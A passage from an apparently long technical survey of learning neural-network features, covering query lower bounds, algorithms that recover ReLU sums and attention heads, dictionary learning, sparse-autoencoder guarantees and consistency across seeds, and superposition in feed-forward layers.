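The statistical-query bounds need no unproven assumption, but they apply only to algorithms that work with averages. For the cosine, these bounds hold even when the outputs are exact, yet Song and colleagues learn it in polynomial time from d + 1 samples if the errors are below roughly exp(−d³). The arccosine of an output gives the position of w·x within its period, up to sign. The lattice-reduction algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász then uses relations between the samples to find the missing whole numbers of periods, and solving linear equations gives w. With d = 100, the permitted error is far smaller than ordinary computer arithmetic can represent, so the method is mainly useful for showing that a statistical-query bound does not rule out every algorithm.

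Stochastic gradient descent also falls outside the model, because it processes samples one at a time. Goel and colleagues note that an unconditional lower bound for it would prove P ≠ NP, since earlier work showed that it can simulate any polynomial-time learner. Their bound covers gradient descent on averages, including versions that add noise to the gradient. It also holds whatever the architecture of the network being trained, so making that network very wide does not help.

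The bounds for sums of ReLUs are also limited to correlational queries, whereas a general query may apply any function to a real-valued output, such as its square. Goel and colleagues give the example of the Hermite polynomials of degree k, which form an uncorrelated family of about dᵏ functions. The counting argument therefore applies to them, but an algorithm that uses general queries can learn them in time polynomial in d and log k. To rule out general queries, Goel and colleagues replace the real output with a random label of 1 or −1 whose average depends on the network.

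All of these are also worst-case results. They show that a class contains some hard functions, and the functions in the proofs rely on precise cancellations that training may never produce. A passive method could work well on the networks people train without contradicting any of the theorems.

### Assumptions that make random samples enough

Passive learning becomes feasible when the features cannot cancel in this way, for example when every coefficient is positive. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the matrix of second moments, the average of f(x)(xxᵀ − I). For a positive sum of k ReLUs, this matrix is positive along the subspace that the directions span and zero perpendicular to it. Its top k eigenvectors therefore approximate the subspace, and the learner can search within it by brute force. The number of samples is d times a polynomial in k/ε′, up to logarithmic factors, but the running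 time includes a factor of about (k/ε′)^(k²). The running time stays polynomial only for k up to about √(log d), which is less than four even for a million dimensions.

For Gaussian inputs, the second-moment matrix equals the average Hessian of f, and averages of f(x) against higher-degree polynomials give the average higher derivatives of f. A passive learner can therefore obtain the tensors that an experimenter would measure with finite differences, but only averaged over the input distribution. If the directions are linearly independent and none of the coefficients averages to zero, one third-derivative tensor is enough to find the directions. In the first hard family with k = 10, every average derivative below order ten is zero, and a tenth-order tensor in 100 dimensions has 10²⁰ entries.

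Passive algorithms also exist for more general responses. According to Liu, the algorithm by Hanie Sedghi and colleagues (2016) requires linearly independent directions, and the one by Kazusato Oko and colleagues (2024) requires nearly orthogonal ones. The first requirement rules out superposition, and the second rules out closely related features.

### The step that needs chosen inputs

The first hard family also shows the advantage of choosing inputs over passively receiving them. Each function f in the family uses k coordinates and is zero whenever any of them is zero. An experimenter who has found one input with a nonzero output can set its coordinates to zero one at a time, restoring each before moving to the next. The output drops to zero for exactly the k coordinates that f uses. In 100 dimensions, this takes 100 more queries.

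A passive learner never sees two inputs that differ in only one coordinate. Among a million Gaussian samples in 100 dimensions, even the closest pair is typically more than seven units apart and differs in every coordinate. The learner therefore cannot use finite differences or bisection.

A passive learner cannot efficiently carry out the search in Liu's algorithm. Random Gaussian samples of the right width are enough to measure the Fourier transform at a given frequency, so the learner could test a proposed direction and, once it knew the direction, recover the response. But measuring the mass of a slice requires pairs of inputs that agree in every coordinate the search has not yet reached. Without such pairs, the learner cannot narrow the search and has to test directions individually, and the number of directions grows exponentially with d.

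### Deeper networks that queries cannot learn

Chosen inputs do not make every network learnable. In 2022 Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka proved that ReLU networks of some constant depth are hard to learn from value queries, even when the goal is only to predict their outputs well on Gaussian inputs. They assume that such networks can compute pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function maps strings of bits to outputs using a secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from a table of random answers, even by querying it on strings of its choice. An algorithm that efficiently learned the function from queries could do so, because it could predict the function's value on a new string, which is impossible for a random table.

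The remaining difficulty is that a network also accepts real numbers, and its output at x = 0.3 might reveal the key. Rounding the inputs can prevent this. The network's first layers turn each coordinate into 1 or −1 with a steep ramp around zero, and a penalty term sets the output to zero if any coordinate is on the ramp. The answer to every real-valued query then follows from the answer to a query on bits, so real-valued queries reveal nothing more. If the ramps are narrow enough, Gaussian inputs rarely fall on them, and a learner that predicts well on average over these inputs still breaks the pseudorandom function.

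This does not contradict Daniely and Granot's theorem for two hidden layers. Each ramp takes two ReLUs with parallel boundaries, so a first layer that rounds d coordinates has at least 2d units, and their theorem allows only d. It also does not rule out methods for particular deeper architectures, and three works from 2026 provide some.

### One attention head

An attention layer, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different positions, takes a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_N called tokens. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, consider a layer with one head and a single number as output:

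f(x₁, …, x_N) = α₁(x₁·v) + … + α_N(x_N·v)

The weights αᵢ are proportional to exp(xᵢᵀWx_N) and sum to one. The experimenter wants to recover the vector v and the d × d matrix W.

A sequence of one token x gives that token a weight of one, so the output is x·v, and d queries of this kind reveal v. To find W, the experimenter sends two tokens, u + e and e, where e is a coordinate vector. The exponents for the two tokens differ by uᵀWe, so the output is

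e·v + (u·v)/(1 + exp(−uᵀWe))

The only unknown is uᵀWe. For example, if e·v = 2, u·v = 2 and the output is 3.245, then the first token has a weight of 0.6225, so uᵀWe = 0.5. Each answer gives one linear equation for the entries of W, so d² such queries are enough to solve for all of them. The method works unless v is zero, in which case the output is always zero and W cannot be determined.

In practice, W often has a rank r well below d, and Bhattamishra and colleagues show that on the order of rd queries are enough in that case. For a width d of 4,096 and a head dimension r of 128, rd is about 524,000, while d² is about 16.8 million. They also prove a version for inexact answers. If the size of W is bounded and the nonzero entries of v are not too small, the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with d and the target accuracy.

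A Transformer layer usually passes the result of attention through a layer of ReLUs. Negating every token leaves the weights αᵢ unchanged and flips the sign of the input to the ReLUs. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the output for the negated sequence removes the ReLUs and leaves a pure attention head. The experimenter can then find W and the combined output vector as before, provided that this vector is not zero. Sequences of one token bypass the attention and give direct access to the ReLU layer, but Bhattamishra and colleagues need a separate algorithm to learn it. They can use Milli and colleagues' algorithm directly, but it requires linearly independent weight vectors. Their complete result therefore covers layers with one head and no more ReLUs than dimensions. They conjecture that a modified version of Daniely and Granot's algorithm could replace Milli and colleagues'.

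### More heads than dimensions

With H heads, the output is a sum of H such functions. As with a sum of ridge functions, no query isolates one term. Two heads with the same W are indistinguishable from a single head with that W whose vector is the sum of theirs. Kim and Kim prove that the only other ambiguities come from the order of the heads and from heads whose vectors sum to zero.

Their algorithm separates the heads by repeating a token. The experimenter sends q + u followed by m copies of q, and subtracts the output for q alone. What remains is

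c₁r₁/(m + r₁) + … + c_Hr_H/(m + r_H)

where r_h = exp(uᵀW_hq) and c_h = u·v_h. As a function of m, this is a ratio of two polynomials, and its values at m = 1, …, 2H determine it completely. The denominator is zero at m = −r₁, …, −r_H, so its roots give every r_h, and the c_h follow. The experimenter repeats this for different u and q, and then has to work out which results belong to the same head. The logarithm of r_h makes this possible because it is linear in u. For one head, the value for u₁ + u₂ is the sum of the values for u₁ and u₂, while values from different heads almost never add up in this way.

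The method recovers every head with probability one if all the W_h are distinct, every v_h is nonzero and the answers are exact. It takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. The passive method by Sitan Chen and Yuanzhi Li, which Kim and Kim cite, runs in time (dN)^O(H³) and learns only to predict the output.

The theorem does not limit the number of heads, H, so heads can outnumber dimensions. Kim and Kim tested eight heads in three dimensions, where the algorithm needs 273 queries for 96 parameters. With 180-digit answers, it recovered every head in all 100 random models. With answers rounded to ordinary double precision, it recovered none of the 100 models to an accuracy of 0.01. With the same rounding, also in three dimensions, it succeeded on 99 of 100 models with two heads, but on only one of 100 with four. More heads mean more roots, and roots that lie close together are very sensitive to errors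 in the values that determine the polynomial. The algorithm handles superposition among heads in exact arithmetic, but fails at the precision with which real models return their outputs.

Kim and Kim extend the method to a ReLU layer that follows the attention and may have more units than dimensions. They prove that the algorithm stops after finitely many queries, but give no polynomial bound on the number. They also assume that no two boundaries are parallel and that different patterns of active units always give different gradients. The triangle of ReLUs from the first section fails the second assumption, because its gradient is zero both when all three units are active and when none is.

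### Polynomial networks with several layers

*Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) recovers networks of any fixed depth, under much stricter assumptions. Each unit raises its input to an even power k of at least four. All weights after the first layer are non-negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. The first layer has r < d units, each later layer is narrower than the one before, and the weight vectors within each layer are linearly independent. The experimenter knows the architecture in advance. The paper excludes k = 2 because quadratic features are ambiguous.

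To find the first layer, the experimenter samples points uniformly from the region where f(x) ≤ 1, using value queries to stay inside it. Suppose for simplicity that r = d, and describe each point by its projections onto the d weight vectors. Because k is even, changing the sign of any projection leaves f unchanged, so the region is symmetric and the projections are uncorrelated. The derivatives of f with respect to the projections are also uncorrelated. The second-moment matrix of the gradients times that of the positions therefore has the weight vectors as its eigenvectors. The method also assumes that the eigenvalues are clearly different, so that the eigenvectors can be separated.

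Once the experimenter knows the first layer, they can choose the inputs to the second. To make the first layer output a chosen list of numbers, they take the k-th root of each and solve linear equations for the input. The roots may be complex, but real queries are enough to calculate f at a complex point because f is a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree. The experimenter then repeats the procedure layer by layer, using a variant based on two Hessians for the last hidden layer.

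For L layers and accuracy δ, the number of queries is at most on the order of d^(L² + O(L))·δ^(−2e), where e ≈ 2.72, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on how well conditioned the weights are. Treating f as an arbitrary polynomial would take about d^(k^(L−1)) queries. With k = 4 and L = 4, the exponent of d would then be 64, compared with 16 plus a multiple of L in the first bound. The guarantee assumes exact real arithmetic.

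The method cannot handle overcomplete layers because it has to invert each layer before it can query the next one. If the first layer has n > d units, its possible outputs form a set of at most d dimensions inside an n-dimensional space, so most lists of n numbers correspond to no input. Both this method and Daniely and Granot's need to choose the next layer's inputs freely, and superposition in the layer before it prevents that.

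## Recovering features from activations instead of outputs

An observer who records a layer's activations, instead of querying the network's outputs, faces a different recovery problem. If the layer represents features as directions, each activation vector has the form

x = Ds = s₁a₁ + … + sₙaₙ

where the columns a₁, …, aₙ of the d × n matrix D are the feature directions and s lists the features' strengths. The observer collects many samples of x, sees neither D nor s, and wants the columns of D. This problem is known as dictionary learning or sparse coding, and D is the dictionary.

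### Sparsity in place of nonlinearity

With value queries, nonlinear responses single out the directions, and every feature may be active at once. Here x depends linearly on the strengths. For any invertible n × n matrix M,

Ds = (DM)(M⁻¹s)

so the dictionary DM, with strengths M⁻¹s, explains every sample as well as D does. Linear responses caused the same failure in the query setting, and this time no choice of input can help, because the observer doesn't choose the inputs.

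The usual remedy is to assume that s is sparse, with at most k of its n entries nonzero. This rules out most matrices M, because they make the strengths M⁻¹s non-sparse even when s is sparse. Matrices that only reorder or rescale the features are still allowed, but they are harmless.

Independent component analysis relies on the assumption that features are independent, rather than sparse. But features of text depend on one another (a French word makes French grammar more likely), so work on neural networks relies mainly on sparsity.

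### Two sparse codes for one vector

Sparsity is not always enough, even for an observer who knows D. Take four directions in three dimensions, ignoring their lengths:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1), a₄ = (1, 1, −1)

The vector (1, 1, 0) equals both a₁ + a₂ and a₃ + a₄. Each sum uses two features with positive strengths, so the vector doesn't determine which pair was present.

In general, if x has two different k-sparse codes, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k columns of D that equals zero. Conversely, moving half the terms of any such combination to the other side of the equation gives two k-sparse codes for the same vector. So every vector has at most one k-sparse code exactly when every 2k columns are linearly independent. Equivalently, the spark of D, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, must be greater than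 2k. In the example the spark is 4, so codes with one feature are unique but codes with two need not be.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the number of active features k can be at most d/2, but the total number of features n has no such limit. For example, with a million feature directions in general position in 1,000 dimensions, up to 500 active features can be recovered, given exact arithmetic and unlimited computing time.

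*Provable Dictionary Learning via Column Signatures* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) notes that finding the code is NP-hard in general, even when D is known. It becomes tractable for k up to about √d if D is incoherent, meaning its columns are nearly perpendicular. For random dictionaries, k can be a constant fraction of d.

### When the samples determine the dictionary

In 2015 Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved that the spark condition also makes D itself unique, given enough samples with enough different combinations of features. Any other dictionary with n columns that gives every sample a k-sparse code must then equal D, except for the order and scaling of the columns.

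The case k = 2 shows why. Samples that contain features i and j lie in the plane spanned by aᵢ and aⱼ. If every four columns are independent, two planes that share a feature meet only along that feature's line, and two that share none meet only at the origin, so the features are the lines where planes cross. In the three-dimensional example, however, the plane of a₁ and a₂ crosses the plane of a₃ and a₄ along (1, 1, 0), which looks like a fifth feature.

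The theorem fixes the number of columns in advance, and a different number can give a different answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of objects that each have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six columns, one for each colour and one for each shape, describes a blue square with two active features, while a dictionary with nine columns, one for each combination, uses only one. Both reproduce the data exactly, and the larger one is sparser.

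Even six columns are not uniquely determined here if every colour and shape appears at the same strength. Adding any vector t to the three colour directions and subtracting it from the three shape directions does not change the vector for any coloured shape. No colour appears without a shape in the data, so the data lack the variety that the theorem requires.

The geometric argument isn't a practical method either. In its simplest form it needs k + 1 samples from every set of k features, and with 1,000 features there are more than 10²³ sets of ten.

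### Polynomial-time dictionary learning

Guarantees for practical algorithms assume that the active features are chosen at random, which lets an algorithm use statistics instead of examining every combination. In an incoherent dictionary, two samples that share a feature tend to have a larger dot product than two that don't. An algorithm can therefore group samples by shared feature and estimate each feature's direction from its group.

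Arora and colleagues describe the limits of this approach. In 2012, Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright covered the case n = d, with k up to about √d. A year later, Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra gave the first polynomial-time guarantee for overcomplete dictionaries, which applied to incoherent dictionaries and k up to slightly below √d. Independent work by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues allowed k up to d^(1/4).

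All three methods require that two random samples share only a few features. With 10,000 features, two samples that each contain 100 share one on average. If each contains 1,000, they share 100 on average, so almost every pair overlaps and an overlap no longer identifies a group.

Arora and colleagues allow k to exceed √d by looking at coordinates of x instead of pairs of samples. For each feature, they search for a signature set, a small group of coordinates to which that feature contributes a lot and every other feature contributes little. The sum of those coordinates rises noticeably whenever the feature is present. This allows k to come within logarithmic factors of d, but the algorithm must try every group of a certain size, so its running time is d raised to a power of log d.

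The method also requires each feature to have large entries in many coordinates and to share few of those coordinates with most other features. Dense random directions don't meet this condition, because at such high k each feature contributes only slightly to each coordinate. Boaz Barak, Jonathan Kelner and David Steurer later used semidefinite programming to reach k = n^(1−δ) in polynomial time, for any fixed δ > 0, when n is proportional to d.

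### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, which are easier to run on large models. An autoencoder with M latents, the entries of its wide middle layer, computes

zⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ·x + bⱼ) and x̂ = z₁w₁ + … + z_M w_M

and training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂ while keeping most latents at zero. An L1 autoencoder does this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the zⱼ. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the K largest latents for each input. The decoder vectors wⱼ are the estimates of the feature directions.

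Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that one way of training such a network recovers every feature. Their theorem assumes random Gaussian directions and samples that each contain exactly k features, chosen uniformly at random and with equal strengths in the simplest version. The number k stays constant as n grows.

Their method, Bias Adaptation, gives each latent a target for how often it should be active. During training, it lowers the offset bⱼ if the latent is active too often and raises it if the latent is almost never active. A latent tends to settle on one feature when its firing rate p is near the feature's frequency f. For large k, the permitted range for p is roughly from f to the smaller of √f and d·f, so it narrows as more features share the same dimensions.

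The theorem requires at least on the order of n·p^(−k) latents. For k = 3, p can be at most about n^(−2/3), so the theorem requires about n³ latents, or a billion for 1,000 features. But in experiments with 65,536 features and three active at a time, about four latents per feature were enough, provided that p was close to f. The theorem guarantees that every feature has a matching latent, but some latents may match no feature.

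The features of a real network appear at very different frequencies, so Chen and colleagues also developed Group Bias Adaptation, which divides the latents into groups with target frequencies from 10% down to 0.01%. They prove the theorem for a single group and say it extends to several.

Other results on autoencoders are less favourable. According to Shi and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2025) find that the optimum of the training objective matches the true features only when the features are extremely sparse. Tang and colleagues (2026) show that some objectives have optimal solutions that do not identify the features. No existing guarantee covers the autoencoders commonly used on a trained language model's activations.

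### Features that appear together

The positive theorems rely on features combining at random, but real features are correlated. The simplest case is a feature that appears only when another is present. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that represent "begins with S" and "is the word *short*". The word *short* then produces a₁ + a₂, while other words beginning with S produce a₁. With the true dictionary, *short* activates two latents at strength 1 each, so the L1 penalty is 2.

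An autoencoder can lower the penalty by giving *short* its own latent along a₁ + a₂ and keeping the first latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction is still perfect. If decoder vectors must have length one, the new latent needs a strength of √2, so the penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41. The objective is therefore lower for a dictionary in which the latent for initial S doesn't activate on *short*.

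David Chanin and colleagues call this effect absorption and, as Shi and colleagues report, found this exception in an autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. More data would not remove it, because the wrong dictionary has the lower loss.

Correlation can also change the directions that a network uses. In the toy models of the first section, overlap between features caused interference that the network had to limit. Prieto and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, study correlated features whose overlap helps the network reconstruct them. When their models had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights, the directions formed clusters and circles similar to those in language models. An autoencoder that merges two such features may describe the network correctly, even though it fails to recover the separate features that generated the data.

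### Training from different random seeds

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so they often test whether repeated training finds the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order. They differed only in the seed, which sets the random initial weights.

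The latents of the two autoencoders were paired one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, to make the average cosine between partners as large as possible. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents met these criteria. Among nine autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

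A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so two shared latents can point in quite different directions.

Results vary widely between studies:

| Work | Model | Latents | Cosine required | Latents with a match in another run |
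|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues, as reported by Shi and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 3,072 | 0.7 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 0.7 | 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 0.7 for both encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 0.7 for both encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | about 66,000 | 0.9 | 0.32% for TopK, 0.37% for Group Bias Adaptation |

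Much of the variation comes from the choice of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the number of latents grows, and that it is higher for L1 autoencoders than for TopK ones. Leask and colleagues used a small L1 autoencoder, so both its size and its type favour agreement.

The last row uses a much stricter threshold, so its low percentages are not comparable with the others. They show that the improvement from Group Bias Adaptation is small by this measure. L1 autoencoders were more consistent than both methods in most comparisons, although Group Bias Adaptation did better among the most strongly activated latents.

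In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders and counted how often each latent in one had a match in the other 95. Most latents had a match in either almost all of the others or almost none. The unstable latents, which rarely had a match, were active less often, and many responded to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

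The unstable latents from different seeds occupied much the same subspace, which suggests that each run learned different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, where the autoencoders found the right subspace but not the individual features in it. In GPT-2, however, the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's, so knowing the subspace does little to narrow down which directions are features.

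### Changing the size of the dictionary

The features an autoencoder learns depend on its size as well as its random seed. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger ones into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already captured, so they could only replace existing latents.

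Some of the replacements, like the blue square, resembled several smaller latents at once. To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. The second autoencoder split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Shi and colleagues report that, with about four active parts per vector, it explained 55% of the variance of 49,152 decoder vectors.

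Leask and colleagues conclude that autoencoders don't find a unique, complete list of indivisible features. This conclusion is sound, but the Einstein example doesn't show that the network itself lacks an Einstein feature. If related features lie close together, as in the models of Prieto and colleagues, a real Einstein direction would also overlap with the directions for science and Germany. Nearly half of the variance is also unexplained.

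### Unstable methods or no true features

Paulo and Belrose take their results as evidence against a universal set of features, and recommend treating an autoencoder's features as one useful way to divide up the activations. They attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the training loss. But training can get stuck in a local optimum even when only one dictionary is correct, so the disagreement might come from the method rather than a lack of true features.

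Experiments on artificial data, where the true features exist by construction, support this reply. Chen and colleagues generated samples from 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half of the samples had three active features each, and the rest had 20. A TopK autoencoder with K = 20 recovered 98% of the features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, but one with K = 30 recovered only 24%. Group Bias Adaptation recovered all of the features across a wide range of target rates, but only 4% when the rates were badly chosen. Shi and colleagues describe another artificial data set, on which an autoencoder explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true directions.

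Better training also makes real autoencoders more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement rises with longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several seeds, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and used them to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, the new autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

Consistency between runs doesn't prove that the features are correct, though. Two runs can learn the same absorbed latent because it lowers the loss in both. They can also agree because they started from the same initialization. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michał Brzozowski and Neo Christopher Chung of one autoencoder design with a reputation for stability. All its runs shared the same initial directions, and its advantage disappeared when those directions were independent.

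Comparing runs therefore cannot show whether a network has a definite set of features. A direct test would need a trained network whose features researchers had established by other means. Shi and colleagues found only partial cases, such as models trained on board games. In a chess model, autoencoder latents scored 0.48 on a measure of how well they captured known properties of the board, while probes trained for those properties scored 0.98 on the same activations. The activations therefore contained information about the board that the autoencoders did not isolate.

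## What the recovered directions are in a neural network

By the uniqueness theorem, a sum of nonlinear Lipschitz ridge functions has only one correct list of lines, whereas a sparse autoencoder may learn different directions on every run. The meaning of those lines depends on which part of a network we take as f. The toy models that introduced superposition are the most favourable case.

### The pentagon

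The model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter hidden vector h = Wx and then tries to rebuild the list. Column wⱼ of W is the direction along which the model writes feature j. The rebuilt strength is

x′ⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

which is a ridge function of h along the same vector. A feature's writing and reading directions can differ in a general network, but this design makes them equal. Anyone who finds the ridge directions of the model's second half has therefore found the superposed features.

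Take the pentagon, in which five features share two dimensions, and suppose that the five vectors have length one and the biases are zero. An experimenter can choose h freely but sees only the sum of the five outputs. The vectors add up to zero, so the sum is

f(h) = ½(|w₁·h| + … + |w₅·h|)

As with the triangle of ReLUs, this determines the lines, which are 36° apart, but not which way each feature points along its line. For example, f is 1.618 at both w₁ and −w₁. If the experimenter knows that the responses are ReLUs, only two of the 32 sign choices are possible, the pentagon and its negation, because any other choice leaves a nonzero linear remainder.

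Reading each output separately restores the signs, because x′₁ is positive at w₁ and zero at −w₁. It also makes the problem trivial, because each output is a single ridge function and three queries where it is positive give its direction. The features overlap in the hidden space, but they mix in the output only if a later step adds them. Unequal weights in that step would also determine the signs. Weights of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 are enough if the responses are known to be ReLUs.

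Trained models of this kind often have negative biases, which filter out interference. With zero biases, a lone feature at full strength produces an output of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. Lengthening the vectors to 1.2 and setting every bias to −0.45 gives outputs of 1 for the feature and 0 for the rest, but the model then also outputs 0 for any lone feature with a strength below 0.31. These biases also make it possible to recover the signs from the summed output, because each crease now lies on the side of the origin that its feature points towards.

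The experimenter also has to query the right space. Suppose they query the whole model, from x to x′, and its biases are zero. The first output is ReLU(w₁·Wx), whose direction in the input space is proportional to (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). That is 51° from the axis of feature 1. The experimenter recovers the features by querying the hidden vector but only mixtures of them by querying the input, which is why Liu assumes a known representation space.

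### The directions of a feed-forward layer

Any fixed read-out of a standard feed-forward layer, such as one coordinate of its output, is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The read-out is therefore a network with one hidden layer, which fits Liu's model exactly. Its feature directions are the neurons' input weights. Each feed-forward layer in the language model GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs, so there are more feature directions than input dimensions, whatever the neurons represent.

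Liu's algorithm would return the neurons' directions if applied to this layer. Someone who can place arbitrary vectors in the middle of a network usually has its weights and could read the same directions from them. The algorithm would be more useful to an attacker who could query the layer without seeing the weights.

Neurons can also respond to a mix of unrelated inputs, which motivated the superposition hypothesis. Shi and colleagues describe a study of Pythia language models in which the sum of three neurons identified one compound word almost perfectly, although each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. In another study, about 100 autoencoder latents explained most of a small Pythia model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The uniquely determined directions can therefore be inconvenient for explaining what a network does.

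A transcoder is a sparse substitute for a feed-forward layer. It has the same form as the layer, but researchers train it to use only a few of its many ReLU units on each input. The uniqueness theorem implies that if a transcoder matched the layer on every possible input, each of its nonlinear directions would lie along the direction of one of the layer's neurons. A transcoder with different, more meaningful directions must therefore disagree with the layer on some inputs. It can still be accurate on ordinary data, which may be enough for an explanation, but the theorem then doesn't guarantee that its directions are the right ones.

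### Concepts spread over many neurons

Computing in superposition lets a layer compute a concept that has no neuron of its own. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair of yes-or-no features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it activates only when at least two of its features are present.

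Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron receives each feature with probability 0.1. Roughly 100 neurons receive both i and j, and their average output approximates "i and j". If i and j are the only features present, all of these neurons output 1, so the average is 1. If i is present with another feature instead of j, only about ten of them activate, and the average is about 0.1. The 10,000 neurons can therefore approximately compute the AND of each of the 499,500 pairs of features, provided that few features are present at once.

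The natural direction for the concept "i and j" is eᵢ + eⱼ, the sum of the two coordinate vectors, with the ridge function ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1). None of the neurons' directions represents this concept. The ridge function nearly equals the average of the 100 neurons on sparse inputs, but when all 1,000 features are present, the ridge function equals 1 and the average is about 101. An algorithm that can query any input would therefore return the 100 random-looking directions, even though the single direction eᵢ + eⱼ better describes what the layer does on sparse data.

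Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error and a fixed number of features present at once, the required number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, the formula still gives about 25 billion neurons before any constant factor. The result shows that features can share neurons in principle, but it does not estimate how many neurons a real network needs.

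Storing d′ sparse features takes only on the order of log d′ dimensions, but computing them takes far more. According to Shi and colleagues, Micah Adler and Nir Shavit prove that a network of fixed depth and precision needs at least on the order of √(d′·log d′) neurons to be able to compute any ordered list of d′ ANDs with a suitable choice of weights. The number of computed features can therefore grow only about as fast as the square of the width, not exponentially. The bound applies to an architecture that must handle a whole family of tasks, so a network for one particular task may need fewer neurons.

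It is less clear that training finds such solutions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a toy model as computing more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The model has 50 neurons and learns to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. Its loss is lower than that of a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes this interpretation. Shi and colleagues explain that the training target accidentally contained a linear mixture of the inputs, and that the model's advantage disappeared when the mixture was removed.

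A later experiment removed the mixture and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half of the inputs and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it spread each input over five to seven neurons, and each neuron was used for 10 to 12 inputs. In every pair of inputs tested, moving one input's activation pattern to the other's neurons moved the largest output to match. This is good evidence for a shared code in a small trained network. The network computes 100 functions, but a query algorithm could find at most 50 ridge directions in it. Superposition among neurons can therefore occur even when the ridge directions are not overcomplete.

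### Mismatches with modern architectures

Many recent language models use gated units instead of ordinary neurons. A gated unit computes

φ(g·x)(u·x)

where g and u are two weight vectors and φ is a fixed activation. It depends on two projections, and unless φ is a polynomial, the product is not a finite sum of ridge functions. It is only a limit of such sums, reached by pairs of ever stronger, opposite features along nearly parallel lines, which Liu's bounds on γ and L exclude. The product can also grow with the square of the distance from the origin, so it need not be Lipschitz. In the special case φ(z) = z, a sum of gated units is a quadratic function, and quadratic functions do not determine their directions.

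Normalisation can also prevent features from being recovered. Before a feed-forward layer, a language model usually rescales its activation vector to a fixed length of about √d, then applies learned adjustments. The layer therefore receives only points near a sphere or an ellipsoid, and its outputs at those points may not determine even one feature. For example, suppose a feature has the response 4z³ − 3z, where z = v·x and v is a unit vector. On the unit circle, this response equals cos 3θ, where θ is the angle between x and v. Rotating v by 120° leaves every output unchanged, so the outputs cannot determine v.

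An experimenter who can access the network's internals can avoid this by inserting vectors after the normalisation step, where the layer accepts vectors of any length. But those vectors are unlike anything the network produces. Even if the window is only 400 wide, Liu's search typically queries points nearly 300 times as far from the origin as a normalised vector.

Querying at such distances is harmless if f is exactly one ungated feed-forward layer, because the layer's formula holds everywhere. It is a problem if f is close to a sum of ridge functions only on ordinary activations. Nearby queries cannot always replace the distant ones, as in the example of the parabolas with straight tails.

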